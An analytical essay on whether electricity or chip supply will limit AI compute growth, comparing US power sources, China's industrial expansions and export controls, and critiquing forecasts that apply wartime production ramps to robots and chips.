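China added roughly 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and more than 500 GW in 2025, about ten times as much as the United States. This comparison overstates the difference in usable electricity, because most of the new capacity was solar and wind. Consumption is a fairer measure. China's electricity consumption grew by about 500 billion kWh in 2025, equivalent to 57 GW of steady use, which is almost twice the power capacity of all the world's AI data centers.

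China is short of chips rather than power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

Smaller rich countries have less generating capacity to draw on. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 GW would be about 25% of Japan's capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of the United Kingdom's.

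### One year of chips, in gigawatts

The power that a year's AI chips need is

facility power = H100-equivalents sold × IT power per H100-equivalent × overhead.

At its recent growth rate, the world will add about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2, Abilene and Microsoft's site near Atlanta work out to between 0.81 and 0.85 kilowatts of IT power each. Taking 0.83 kilowatts and an overhead of 1.3,

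33 million × 0.83 kW × 1.3 ≈ 35 GW.

That fits the other evidence, since doubling the 30 GW at the end of 2025 would add 30 GW. The power needed depends on the mix of chips. Amazon's New Carlisle data center in Indiana, which uses Amazon's own chips, needs about 50% more power for the same computing capacity.

If 70% of the chips go to the United States, those chips will need about 25 GW. The table gives rough ranges for how much power each source could supply to American AI data centers, counting from the end of 2026. The ranges assume strong demand and high prices but no emergency powers. The table lists solar at its average output, which is about a quarter of its rated capacity.

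| Source (GW, cumulative) | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare grid capacity, including flexible connections | 5–12 | 20–45 | 40–75 |
| Large gas turbines | 2–4 | 12–30 | 40–90 |
| Small turbines, engines and fuel cells | 4–8 | 15–30 | 30–60 |
| Solar with batteries | 1–3 | 6–15 | 15–40 |
| Nuclear | 0 | 0–1 | 2–5 |
| Total | 12–27 | 53–121 | 127–270 |
| Needed if chip sales stay at the 2026 level | 25 | 75 | 125 |
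| Needed if power demand from new chips grows 1.8-fold a year | 25 | 150 | 560 |

The last row divides the current 2.5-fold growth in computing capacity by the roughly 1.4-fold yearly improvement in energy efficiency. The supply rows are judgments, and anyone who knows the turbine market well could reasonably change them by a third. The nuclear figure is low despite much publicity. The IEA counts 45 GW of conditional agreements between data center operators and small-reactor projects, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, but few if any of those reactors are likely to be running within five years.

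Even on the low estimates, the United States could power another five years of chips at the 2026 rate, though some chips would have to wait for power and there would be room for hardly any growth in the power that new chips need each year. The high estimates would support growth of about 1.4-fold a year in that power, but could not sustain the current growth rate for three years. With better efficiency, the computing capacity sold each year could grow between 1.4- and 2-fold a year before American power ran short.

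Judging by these figures, some forecasts of AI's power needs also look too low already. In 2025 Anthropic, a large buyer of computing capacity, expected the American AI industry to need at least 50 GW by 2028. If 70% of the world's AI capacity is in the United States, the country will have about 46 GW at the end of 2026, before subtracting any retired chips.

### Power or chips

People who think power will run out first can point to the turbine backlogs and to chips that can't be installed. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company was no longer short of chips but of powered buildings to put them in. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) also calls energy the bottleneck, but argues that America has enough electricity and struggles to deliver it to the right places.

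Berg and Ho disagree, arguing that power would not hold back a national project before chips did. The government could give the project's turbine orders priority under the Defense Production Act, or requisition electricity from plants near an existing site. They admit that power plants above 3 GW have usually taken about five years, but argue that a government can go faster, citing Egypt, where Siemens and its partners built three 4.8 GW gas plants in about two and a half years.

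However, their estimate of 7.4 GW for 27 million H100-equivalents is probably too low, because it assumes that chips working at 40% of their peak speed draw 40% of their peak power. Data centers average 60% to 80% of their capacity, and their supply has to cover the peak. Without that assumption, the project needs 18.5 GW. Berg and Ho calculate that raising the planned supply at Abilene to 7.4 GW would take only about 2% of Texas's generating capacity, and that a site at Homer City in Pennsylvania would need about 6% of that state's. For 18.5 GW, the shares are about 10% and 29%. Texas could perhaps supply that much, but in Pennsylvania it would be very hard, and the project would have to spread over several states. Ostrovsky expects AI companies to train across linked data centers if a single site can't get enough power.

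The strongest argument for the optimists is that buyers have been able to get more power by paying more. They can rent turbines, pay other users to cut back or build where electricity is available. Memory buyers paid much higher prices in 2026 but got almost no extra memory, because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has almost no substitutes, even partial ones.

Worldwide, chips therefore look like the tighter limit through 2027, with memory the most likely part to run short. Power is already the tighter limit for many individual developers, especially those who want a gigawatt at one American site within two years and have no turbines on order. Chips are also the tighter limit in China, while a large buildout in Britain or France would probably be limited by power first.

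The answer could change around 2029, when new memory plants and fabs come into use. If a government sped up chip production as it once sped up aircraft production, it would have to order turbines and transformers for the grid at the same time as the fabs. This equipment now takes three to five years to arrive, as long as a fab takes to build, so ordering it later could leave the new chips without enough power.

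## China's solar, battery and shipbuilding expansion

China's experience is evidence of how far a state can raise production over many years without a war. Its factories make more than 80% of the world's solar modules and roughly three-quarters of its lithium-ion batteries, and its yards completed 56% of the world's new ship tonnage in 2025. The government has also spent decades trying to build a leading chip industry, with much less success.

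### Output since 2020

The ship figures for 2024 and 2025 come from China's industry ministry, as reported in Global Times and Asia News Network's *China retains spot as largest shipbuilder*. The other figures are approximate industry totals. The battery column covers batteries for vehicles and energy storage.

| Year | Solar modules (GW) | Annual multiplier | Batteries (GWh) | Annual multiplier | Ships (million deadweight tons) | Annual multiplier |
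|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 125 | – | 83 | – | 38.5 | – |
| 2021 | 182 | 1.5 | 220 | 2.6 | 39.7 | 1.0 |
| 2022 | 289 | 1.6 | 546 | 2.5 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 520 | 1.8 | 778 | 1.4 | 42.3 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 590 | 1.1 | 1,100 | 1.4 | 48.2 | 1.1 |
| 2025 | 600 | 1.0 | 1,760 | 1.6 | 53.7 | 1.1 |

Battery output grew 21-fold in five years, or about 1.8-fold a year, doubling every 14 months. This was the fastest of the Chinese expansions, but it was well short of the wartime rate: American military aircraft output, measured by weight, grew 95-fold over the five years to 1944. However, the battery makers expanded while the rest of the economy carried on as usual, and they kept growing quickly after they were already large. The output they added in 2025 was about three times their total output in 2021.

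Growth rates are lower over longer periods. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2019), in *China's Industrial Policy*, found that Chinese output of cars, car parts, steel and solar equipment grew 20- to 30-fold between 1998 and 2013, or 1.22- to 1.25-fold a year. American aircraft output, measured by weight, achieved similar total growth in the three years from 1940 to 1943.

China's ship output rose from about 14.5 million deadweight tons in 2006 to 77 million in 2011, an average increase of 1.4-fold a year, then fell by more than half after demand collapsed. Chinese yards completed 58.05 million tons in the first nine months of 2026, up 50.7% from a year earlier, according to Global Times' *GT Voice* (2026). China's shipbuilding association puts that at 63.6% of the world total.

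At that pace, 2026 output would be about 77 million tons, the same as in 2011, so some of this year's growth is probably old capacity coming back into use. Yards have orders for 399 million tons, about five years of work. *China Dominates as Global Shipbuilding Orderbook Hits Record* (Zou, 2026) reports that the world's total orders recently passed the previous record, set in the boom of 2008.

### Land, loans and protected customers

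The central government usually sets a target, and provinces and cities do much of the work to meet it. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) describes this process in shipbuilding. A 2006 plan called for 15 million deadweight tons a year by 2010 and 22 million by 2015, and the yards met both goals several years early. Meeting a target is weak evidence of speed unless the target was demanding, and Roosevelt's aircraft targets were much harder to reach.

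Twelve provinces named shipbuilding a pillar or strategic industry in their plans for 2006 to 2010. They offered cheap coastal land and quick licenses, and Jiangsu province set up special banks to lend to shipyards. State-directed banks also lent to the ships' buyers, which helped new yards win customers who had never heard of them.

Some cities buy shares in the companies they want to attract. Hefei, in eastern China, invested in the electric-car maker NIO in 2020, when the company was short of cash, and put up most of the initial money for CXMT, now China's largest memory chip maker. Like the Defense Plant Corporation in 1940, the city took on risk that private investors would not.

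China also protected its battery makers' home market. From about 2015 to 2019, an electric car in practice qualified for subsidies only if its battery came from a maker on an approved list, which left out the big South Korean companies. *Why China Succeeds* (2026) argues that this gave Chinese companies sales and experience before they had to face foreign competition. It also credits the growing supply of engineering graduates and a ruling that shielded makers of one common battery type from foreign patent claims. The argument is plausible for batteries, but they were chosen as an example after they had succeeded, and similar support over several decades did not produce a world-leading maker of gasoline cars or airliners.

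Because many local governments back their own companies, dozens of firms can expand at once, and the industry doesn't depend on any one of them. These firms also tend to locate near their suppliers. In robotics, Denain and Rivière note that Chinese suppliers, assemblers and customers share manufacturing clusters, which lets them improve parts much faster than their more scattered Japanese rivals.

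### Tesla in Shanghai

Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial cars in eight months in 2019. Denain and Rivière say 10 to 12 months is more usual for a Chinese factory. Shanghai provided the site, but Tesla had to give it back unless it invested about 14 billion yuan ($2 billion) there over five years and paid at least 2.2 billion yuan a year in taxes from the end of 2023. Chinese banks lent much of the money.

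The plant made roughly 150,000 cars in 2020 and more than 480,000 in 2021, so high-volume production took about two years from groundbreaking. The eight-month figure greatly understates the time needed to reach large output, as does the date of Chrysler's first tank. Tesla was also copying a car it already made in California.

Chinese fabs in VerWey's sample took an average of 701 days from the start of construction to production, nearly three times as long as Tesla's factory, although their builders had the same fast permits and experienced crews.

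### What the ship subsidies achieved

China doesn't publish its shipbuilding subsidies, so economists have to infer them. Barwick and colleagues modeled shipyards in China, Japan and South Korea from 1998 to 2014, with each yard deciding whether to open, invest, produce or close. They estimated what Chinese yards' costs would have been without subsidies, and treated the unexplained drop in costs after 2006 as subsidy. *Industrial Policy* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2024) puts the drop in production costs at 13% to 20% per ship. The method can mistake other improvements for subsidies if they happened at the same time.

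| Type of subsidy, 2006–2013 | Estimated value (billion yuan) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entry (cheap land, easy licenses) | 431 | 69% |
| Production (cheap steel, export credit) | 156 | 25% |
| Investment (cheap loans, tax breaks) | 37 | 6% |
| Total | 624 | 100% |

ChinaTalk's *Chinese Shipbuilding Industrial Policy* puts subsidies to Chinese shipbuilders at about $91 billion, compared with roughly $250 billion in revenue over the same years. Barwick and colleagues estimate that the subsidies raised investment by 140% and China's share of the world market by over 40%. About 70% of the extra output replaced production in Japan and South Korea, so world output grew much less than China's did.

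If the 40% is a relative increase, China would have had about 70% of its actual share without subsidies. An earlier study by Kalouptsidi found a larger effect. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of the field, it found that China's industry would have been half as large without them. Subsidies therefore multiplied output by perhaps 1.4 to 2 over several years, while output rose more than fivefold between 2006 and 2011. Most of that growth seems to have had other causes, including a worldwide boom in ship orders that began around 2003.

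The subsidies were mostly wasted as a way to raise profits, since each dollar spent added only 18 cents to Chinese yards' lifetime earnings. Entry subsidies were the most wasteful because they attracted small, inefficient yards. More than 30 new yards opened in China each year during the boom, compared with about one a year each in Japan and South Korea. When ship prices collapsed in 2008, many yards had no orders but still had to pay managers and maintain their docks. The government stopped approving new yards in 2009 and later directed its support to a list of selected companies.

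Timing mattered almost as much as the type of subsidy. In Barwick and colleagues' model, subsidies for production and investment return 38 cents per dollar in a boom and 70 cents in a slump, because expanding is more expensive when other firms are expanding too. American aircraft makers began their wartime expansion when many workers and factories were idle. A crash program for AI compute would start in a boom, when builders and toolmakers already have more orders than they can fill.

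The yards also showed little sign of learning by doing, perhaps because China expanded mainly in bulk carriers, whose technology was already mature. In the Liberty yards, by contrast, hours per ship fell by more than half.

The shipbuilding expansion had benefits outside the industry. Barwick and colleagues estimate that the extra ships cut freight rates by 6% and raised China's trade by about $144 billion a year, though the country's gain is much smaller than the increase in trade. China's navy may have benefited too.

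Subsidies for electric cars appear to have returned far more per yuan than those for ships. *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026) estimates that 210 billion yuan of subsidies in 2024 raised producers' gains by 536 billion yuan, or about 2.6 yuan per yuan spent. The comparison with ships is loose because the two studies use different models and the car estimate covers only 2024, after earlier subsidies had helped build the industry.

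### Too many factories

By 2024, China's solar makers could produce more than 1,000 GW of modules a year, nearly twice what the world was installing. Module prices fell by more than half in about two years. Several of the largest companies each lost billions of yuan in 2024, and five of them cut about 87,000 jobs.

Chinese officials call this "involution", meaning competition in which everyone works harder and nobody gets ahead. In July 2025 China's leaders promised to curb it. Regulators have since pressed companies not to sell below cost, and in January 2026 the government announced that from April it would stop refunding tax on solar exports. Local governments make closures difficult, because each wants factories to close in other cities rather than its own.

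American war plants also ended up with too much capacity, but the government canceled their orders. Because of its surplus, China already has much of the plant it would need if demand for solar modules suddenly doubled, while makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have no such spare capacity.

### Fast growth in older chips

SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, had revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 33.9% from a year earlier (凤凰网, *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%*, 2026). It sold 3.03 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers, up 21% from 2.50 million a year before (文, *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*, 2026), a rate that would double wafer sales about every three and a half years. The rest of the revenue growth came from higher prices and a more expensive mix of products.

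SMIC's plants ran at 97.3% of capacity, and that capacity grew by less than 2% during the quarter, so growing much faster would require new fabs. SMIC does not disclose how many of its wafers use its most advanced process. Much of the recent demand is for older chips, such as the power and control chips in AI servers (中财网, *中芯国际Q3超预期 AI配套芯片拉动成熟制程供不应求*, 2026).

CXMT has grown faster. Hefei and a local partner founded the company in 2016, and it is now the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM memory, with 10% of global revenue. Li (2026), in *CXMT's US$4B IPO fuels DRAM capacity race toward 350,000 wafers a month*, reports that it raised $4 billion in July and is expanding toward 350,000 wafers a month. TechSpot's *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers* (2026) doesn't make clear what period its higher figure covers. The 720,000 would fit a quarterly count,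 which works out to 240,000 a month. If the 18-fold growth took five or six years, output rose 1.6- to 1.8-fold a year from a small start.

CXMT aims to have 30% of the DRAM market by 2030, according to *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* (Shilov, 2026). If the market's total output grows by 10% to 15% a year, CXMT would have to increase its output by about 40% to 50% a year, about as fast as Chinese shipbuilding grew before 2011. Shilov notes that limited access to advanced tools is an obstacle.

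### Slow growth in AI chips

China's AI chip makers are much further behind. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Each is less powerful than an H100, so together they would make up less than 2% of the computing capacity the world is on course to add this year.

Huawei is designing new chips quickly. In September it brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). The Ascend 960 should go on sale in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026).

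HBM is a large part of the problem. CXMT planned to start limited production of HBM3E, the type in many current AI chips, by the end of 2026. But only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix (Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026)). In tests, its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that small-scale production has begun. But according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year* (2026), no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November, and Huawei was shipping its own brand without saying who made it.

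If CXMT raised its yield to 70%, it would get 2.3 to 3.5 times as much HBM from the same wafers. Its output could therefore grow very fast for a year or two, but mostly because it is catching up.

The United States tightened controls on exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024. Reuters found that Chinese chip makers now look for HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times as much. Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers have raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50%. Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026).

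### Working without EUV

The Dutch government has never let ASML deliver an EUV machine to China. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of many other advanced chip-making tools, and the Netherlands and Japan followed in 2023.

SMIC can still make 7-nanometer-class chips, which are several years behind TSMC's best, using older lithography machines with a longer wavelength. To print patterns finer than one exposure allows, it splits them across several masks and exposes the layer once with each. A layer that needs four exposures takes four times as much machine time as a layer that needs one. The exposures also have to line up with each other, and every extra step can ruin some dies. If 20 extra steps each leave 99% of the dies unharmed, only 82% survive all of them. SMIC can pay for more exposures, but each machine then produces fewer wafers.

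Press reports in December 2025 described a Chinese prototype machine in Shenzhen that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government reportedly wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Chinese tools are already useful for less advanced chipmaking steps, and CXMT is speeding up its tests of them (Li 2026, *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26*).

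Export controls have also helped Chinese chip makers by removing competitors. Huawei says, based on its own data, that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews (2026), *Глава Huawei*). *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that Chinese companies are likely to gain a much larger share. Chinese customers accounted for 90.8% of SMIC's sales in the third quarter (Ma (2026), *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*). The controls have thus given these companies a protected market like the one China once created for its battery makers, and their main constraint is now supply.

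### A harder product or missing tools?

China's slow progress could mean that money and state direction can't speed up advanced chips much, unlike solar panels. Solar makers could buy complete production lines from Western equipment companies and then learn to build cheaper ones. A chip maker with every tool still has to make hundreds of steps work together. Intel had the tools, the money and decades of experience but still fell years behind TSMC in the late 2010s. SMIC began making 14-nanometer chips in late 2019, about four years after TSMC reached volume production with a comparable process, and before most of the export controls existed.

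Or China may have started late and then lost access to the tools. TSMC was founded in 1987, SMIC in 2000 and CXMT in 2016. Chinese companies expanded quickly in older processors and ordinary memory, where they could buy most of what they needed. They have struggled most with the products that the controls were meant to stop.

Both explanations seem partly right. The controls probably account for most of the current gap in AI chip volume, since SMIC could make far more chips with EUV machines. But the controls work only because those machines are so hard to copy. A ban on shipyard cranes or solar furnaces would probably have delayed China by a few years at most, while the EUV ban has already lasted about seven.

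TSMC and SK Hynix could grow faster than China's AI chip output has, because they can buy the chipmaking tools, but not as fast as its solar and battery output. CXMT's ordinary memory business is a better comparison. It had state money, strong demand and access to most of the tools it needed, yet it appears to have grown by less than a factor of two a year.

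## How AI projections use the wartime figures

Most AI projections that cite the Second World War are about robots rather than chips. They assume that AI can already do most physical jobs and estimate how fast factories could build machines for it to control. Some use a length of time from the war, and others use a growth rate. The one projection about AI compute uses a share of GDP.

### A billion robots from car plants

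Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimated how many humanoid robots the world's car factories could make if they switched products. Todd, who co-founded the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, worked from weight:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg × 50% ÷ 80 kg per robot ≈ 840 million robots a year.

The 50% allows for capacity lost in the switch. Todd rounds the result to a billion and suggests that factories might reach that level in under five years. The estimate's only wartime input is the time American car companies needed to switch to planes and tanks, which Todd describes as "a matter of years". Todd also warns that reaching a billion could take much longer if car plants turn out to be unsuitable. Output that starts at 10,000 robots and doubles every year would need 17 years.

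Going from 10,000 to a billion in five years means growing tenfold every year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, suggested the same pace in a comment on Todd's estimate, based on wartime aircraft production. By his reading, combat aircraft output rose about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year.

The official figures support a tenfold increase over two years rather than one, since the weight of military aircraft produced rose 12-fold from 1940 to 1942. Even if the number of robots grew tenfold in each of two years and then doubled three times, 10,000 robots would become only 8 million, less than 1% of a billion. If the number grew as aircraft weight did from 1939 to 1944, it would reach 950,000. Todd replied that five years of tenfold growth sounded like a lot and that the war economy hadn't quite achieved it. Production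 of penicillin and synthetic rubber each grew more than tenfold in one year, but from almost nothing.

Weight is also a poor measure of what a factory can make. Ford's car complex had only a tenth of the tools the company needed to make aircraft engines. A commenter on Todd's essay objected that the flow of parts usually limits a car plant, which is why suppliers cluster for miles around it. Making a billion humanoid robots a year would take about 2,000 times as many reducers, the precision gears in their joints, as the world now makes. Todd cited an estimate that their batteries would need ten times the world's current lithium production.

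The wartime figures don't carry over directly to AI compute, because car plants can't make chips. The nearest equivalent is converting phone-chip production lines to make AI chips. Converting all of them would give a one-time increase in AI chip output, by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7.

### The bomber plant and AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent (far better than people at every mental task) at the end of 2027. In 2028 the United States and China create special economic zones where AI plans the factories and governments waive regulations. By the end of that year the factories make a million robots a month.

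*AI 2027* briefly recalls that the United States and other countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks in wartime, and imagines something similar but faster. In a footnote, it estimates that the conversion would go at about five times the wartime speed if a million superintelligences ran it, and calls this a reasonable but very uncertain guess.

Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote the scenario, makes a better-known comparison with bombers in a separate Astral Codex Ten essay, *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. The essay recounts that the government asked Ford for a bomber factory, and three years later Willow Run was making a bomber an hour. The argument is that if bureaucrats in the 1940s could do that in three years, superintelligence could do it in one. Alexander says twice that he is skeptical.

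Three years is about right for Willow Run, but one bomber an hour is too high. The plant averaged one every 2.2 hours around the clock in 1944, so the hourly figure probably counts only working hours in a good month. More importantly, Willow Run's timeline shows how long an excellent manufacturer with ample money took to start a new factory, so it is weak evidence of how fast anyone could convert an existing one.

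*AI 2027* also uses a peacetime comparison. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 750,000 cars a year weighing two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. The plant itself probably weighs well under a million tons, judging by the weight of the Empire State Building. It would then produce its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in less than a year too. But the plant buys its steel, glass and electronics from other companies, and the calculation leaves out the weight of their factories, mines and power stations.

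In the scenario, production reaches a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, about a year after superintelligence arrives. Denain and Rivière considered 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible after three years with human managers. The scenario therefore needs production to grow at least three times as fast as in a fairly optimistic forecast without superintelligence. However, its robots may include types simpler than humanoids.

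### Doubling times from prices

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, estimates that robots could at first double their own number in about a year. The paper bases this estimate on two calculations from current prices and uses no wartime data. Both calculations assume that AI can control machines as well as people control their bodies.

The first compares what American manufacturing adds in value each year with the capital it uses:

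doubling time ≈ capital ÷ yearly value added = $5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion ≈ 2 years.

("Billions" in the note is evidently a mistake.) Forethought then assumes AI management would cut this by a factor of 2 to 4, to a year or less.

The second estimate is based on how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times as much, and Forethought doubles that to account for skilled direction, so the robot's work is worth $240,000 a year. A robot that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But a doubling in five months would require building new factories within weeks, so Forethought lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. It then shortens the estimate because AI would replace paid engineers and managers.

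These ratios treat every dollar of manufacturing capacity as interchangeable. But if Zeiss is already making as many mirrors as it can, a furniture plant's capacity doesn't add another. The method may work as an average over decades, when companies have time to expand production of whatever is in short supply. It is much weaker for the first few years of a ramp, when a shortage of a single input can hold back everything else.

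Forethought also expects a large gain before robots arrive, from AI directing human workers. It multiplies factors of 2 for better workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for office workers who move to manual jobs, then rounds the result down to 10. A forum version of the note, *The industrial explosion*, predicts this gain within a few years. Some of these factors look too high. *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, from a series that estimates growth after full automation, uses data on American factories. A plant at the 90th percentile of its industry makes about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and only about a third of such differences comes from things AI could fix, such as management. That suggests a gain of less than 20% from better-run plants, compared with Forethought's factor of 3.

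The same series improves on the price ratios by tracking what 398 American industries buy from each other. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* finds that a fully automated economy could double in about a year with today's technology if it reinvested everything, or in about two years with moderate saving. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* estimates how long today's economy would take to reach that state. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines, so energy production would take about four years to double for the first time.

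One reader of part 1 argued that doubling leading-edge chip production every year might be the main bottleneck. The author replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that building more plants at once can make up for long construction times. Another reader suggested that EUV lithography might be hard to scale up quickly, but that production of older types of chip would be easy to scale up.

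The author's reply is reasonable for an economy that has already rebuilt itself for growth. Over the next five years, though, the readers' case seems stronger, because extra fabs started at the same time would all need machines from ASML, whose orders already cover almost all of 2027. The author also acknowledged that the data could hide a semiconductor bottleneck inside a larger industry.

### The projection about chips

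Berg and Ho took only the project's budget, as a share of GDP, from history. They got 27 million H100-equivalents by extending the trend in Nvidia's revenue and assuming that the project would get most of the American share. The two methods give similar results because an Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year is close to the about $230 billion that American buyers were already on course to spend.

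Their project therefore mostly gathers chips that companies would have bought anyway. This is useful for training one very large model, and Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would move the largest training run forward by about a year. But pooling adds nothing to world chip output, so it doesn't test how fast output could grow.

The forecast was also too low. The world will have about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If 70% of them are in the United States, the country will have about 37 million, well above what Berg and Ho expected a national project to have a year later. Their estimate left out Google's chips, but that explains only part of the difference.

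### Epoch AI's multipliers, recomputed

Denain and Rivière's study for Epoch AI makes the most systematic use of wartime growth rates. It compares the annual growth multiplier before and after each of six demand shocks. The last column shows the multiplier after the shock divided by the multiplier before it.

| Case | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
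| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.45 |
| World FPV drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

Denain and Rivière give a range of 1.4 to 2.2 for the most comparable cases. Four of the six cases fall inside it. Rubber is far above, but there is good reason to exclude it because the industry barely existed. Drones are below, which is awkward because they are the most recent case and their parts are the most similar to those of robots. The drone figure is probably low because it counts worldwide production. Ukraine's output of all types of drones grew much faster, by about 1.8-fold in 2025 and 2.5-fold in 2026.

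They then multiply a product's current growth rate by this range. For humanoids, they assume that output reaches 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 and is by then doubling every 9 months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that rate by 1.4 gives 3.5-fold growth a year, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives 5.5-fold. After three years, output would be 9 to 33 million a year. They round this to roughly 10 to 30 million, then lower it to allow for factories and gears.

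AI compute also grows 2.5-fold a year now. Someone who used only the first half of the method would therefore predict that a government program could raise that to between 3.5- and 5.5-fold a year.

### Why the first half isn't enough

All six products in the table grew quickly, which is why analysts remember them. The inputs they depended on grew much more slowly. American electricity output grew 12% in 1939 and then 11.6% a year until 1944, so its growth did not speed up (an acceleration of 1.0). Copper mines produced less in 1945 than in 1942. American shell production on its own also grew slowly after 2022, at about 1.3-fold a year. A reference class for memory or EUV machines should include some slow cases like these.

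The historian Adam Tooze argues in *Against historic normalization* that people who turn to history in uncertain times often choose stories with a reassuring ending. The famous wartime ramps are such stories, since the factories eventually delivered. General Dynamics' shell plant in Texas also had money and urgency, but after nearly two years it had not made one usable part.

Small starting quantities also raise the multipliers. American tanks are the only product in the table whose output was already more than doubling each year before the shock. Their growth still sped up by a factor of 1.7, which is the best evidence that fast growth can accelerate further. But the American tank industry was tiny at the time, whereas AI chips already use most of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers and nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

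The method also involves an arbitrary choice about how to measure the increase in growth. For fighters, growth rose from 25% to 180% a year, so the annual multiplier became 2.2 times as large (from 1.25 to 2.8), while the growth rate became seven times as large. Applying these two ratios to a product that was growing at some other rate gives very different predictions, and six cases are too few to show which ratio applies to other products.

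For AI chips, however, the most important objection is that the demand shock has already happened. Large private orders began in late 2022, and total spending has since approached 3% of GDP. The current 2.5-fold growth belongs in the table's "after" column, so multiplying it by a wartime acceleration counts the shock twice. The aircraft industry did speed up after a second shock, when American orders followed British and French ones, but in 1940 it was still far smaller relative to the economy than AI spending is now.

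### Could AI run production 2 to 10 times faster?

Todd guesses that superintelligence could ramp up production 2 to 10 times faster than any ramp in history. Alexander's argument about Willow Run implies a factor of 3, and *AI 2027* uses about 5. All three figures are guesses, but one can check them against the causes of the historical delays.

Better planning would have helped a great deal in the war. It could have shortened the dispute over tax rules in 1940, prevented the excessive orders of 1942 and spared Ford from redrawing the B-24. An AI with data from every plant might also have quickly settled the 1943 argument over whether managers or materials were holding back aircraft output.

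Knowing more did not always save time, though, since the B-24's own designer opened a new plant that started about as slowly as Ford's.

The table below uses a new fab to show where the limits are today. The middle column gives the usual durations for a large American project. The right-hand column is a rough estimate of the time that would remain if AI made no planning mistakes, the government approved everything immediately, and all the machines were ready on time.

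| Stage | Usual time | With near-perfect planning |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and design | 12–18 months | 1 month |
| Shell and cleanroom | 15–30 months | 7 months |
| Tool installation | 6–12 months | 4 months |
| Process qualification | 4–8 months | 4 months |
| Ramp to full rate | 12–24 months | 5 months |

The right-hand column adds up to 21 months. The usual stages overlap, so this total should be compared with the three to five years that TSMC's chief executive gives for the whole process. That makes the AI-run project 1.7 to 2.9 times as fast. Permitting time shrinks most because permitting consists almost entirely of decisions. Qualification time shrinks least because engineers still have to wait for at least one finished batch of wafers.

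*The AI industrial explosion part 3* makes a similar distinction. Its model of an AI-run economy removes all regulatory time and shortens construction to the fastest times demonstrated, but keeps a minimum time for processes such as hardening concrete and improving a fab's yield. It also ignores waiting lists, on the grounds that a backlog measures the length of a queue, not the time needed to build something. That makes sense for a long-run growth rate, but a chip maker that wants an EUV machine in 2027 still has to wait behind the customers who have already ordered one.

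The same source gives a formula for how much a construction delay slows an economy that reinvests all its output. If each unit of capital makes *a* units of new capital a year, and new capital takes *L* years to come into use, the growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *a* × e^(−*g* × *L*).

| New capital per unit of capital, per year | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a two-year delay |
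|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 20 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 14 months |

Making capital twice as productive would halve the doubling time if new plants could be built instantly, but shortens it by only 29% if they take two years to build. A superintelligent manager who got twice as much from every machine would therefore speed up growth in such an industry by much less than a factor of 2.

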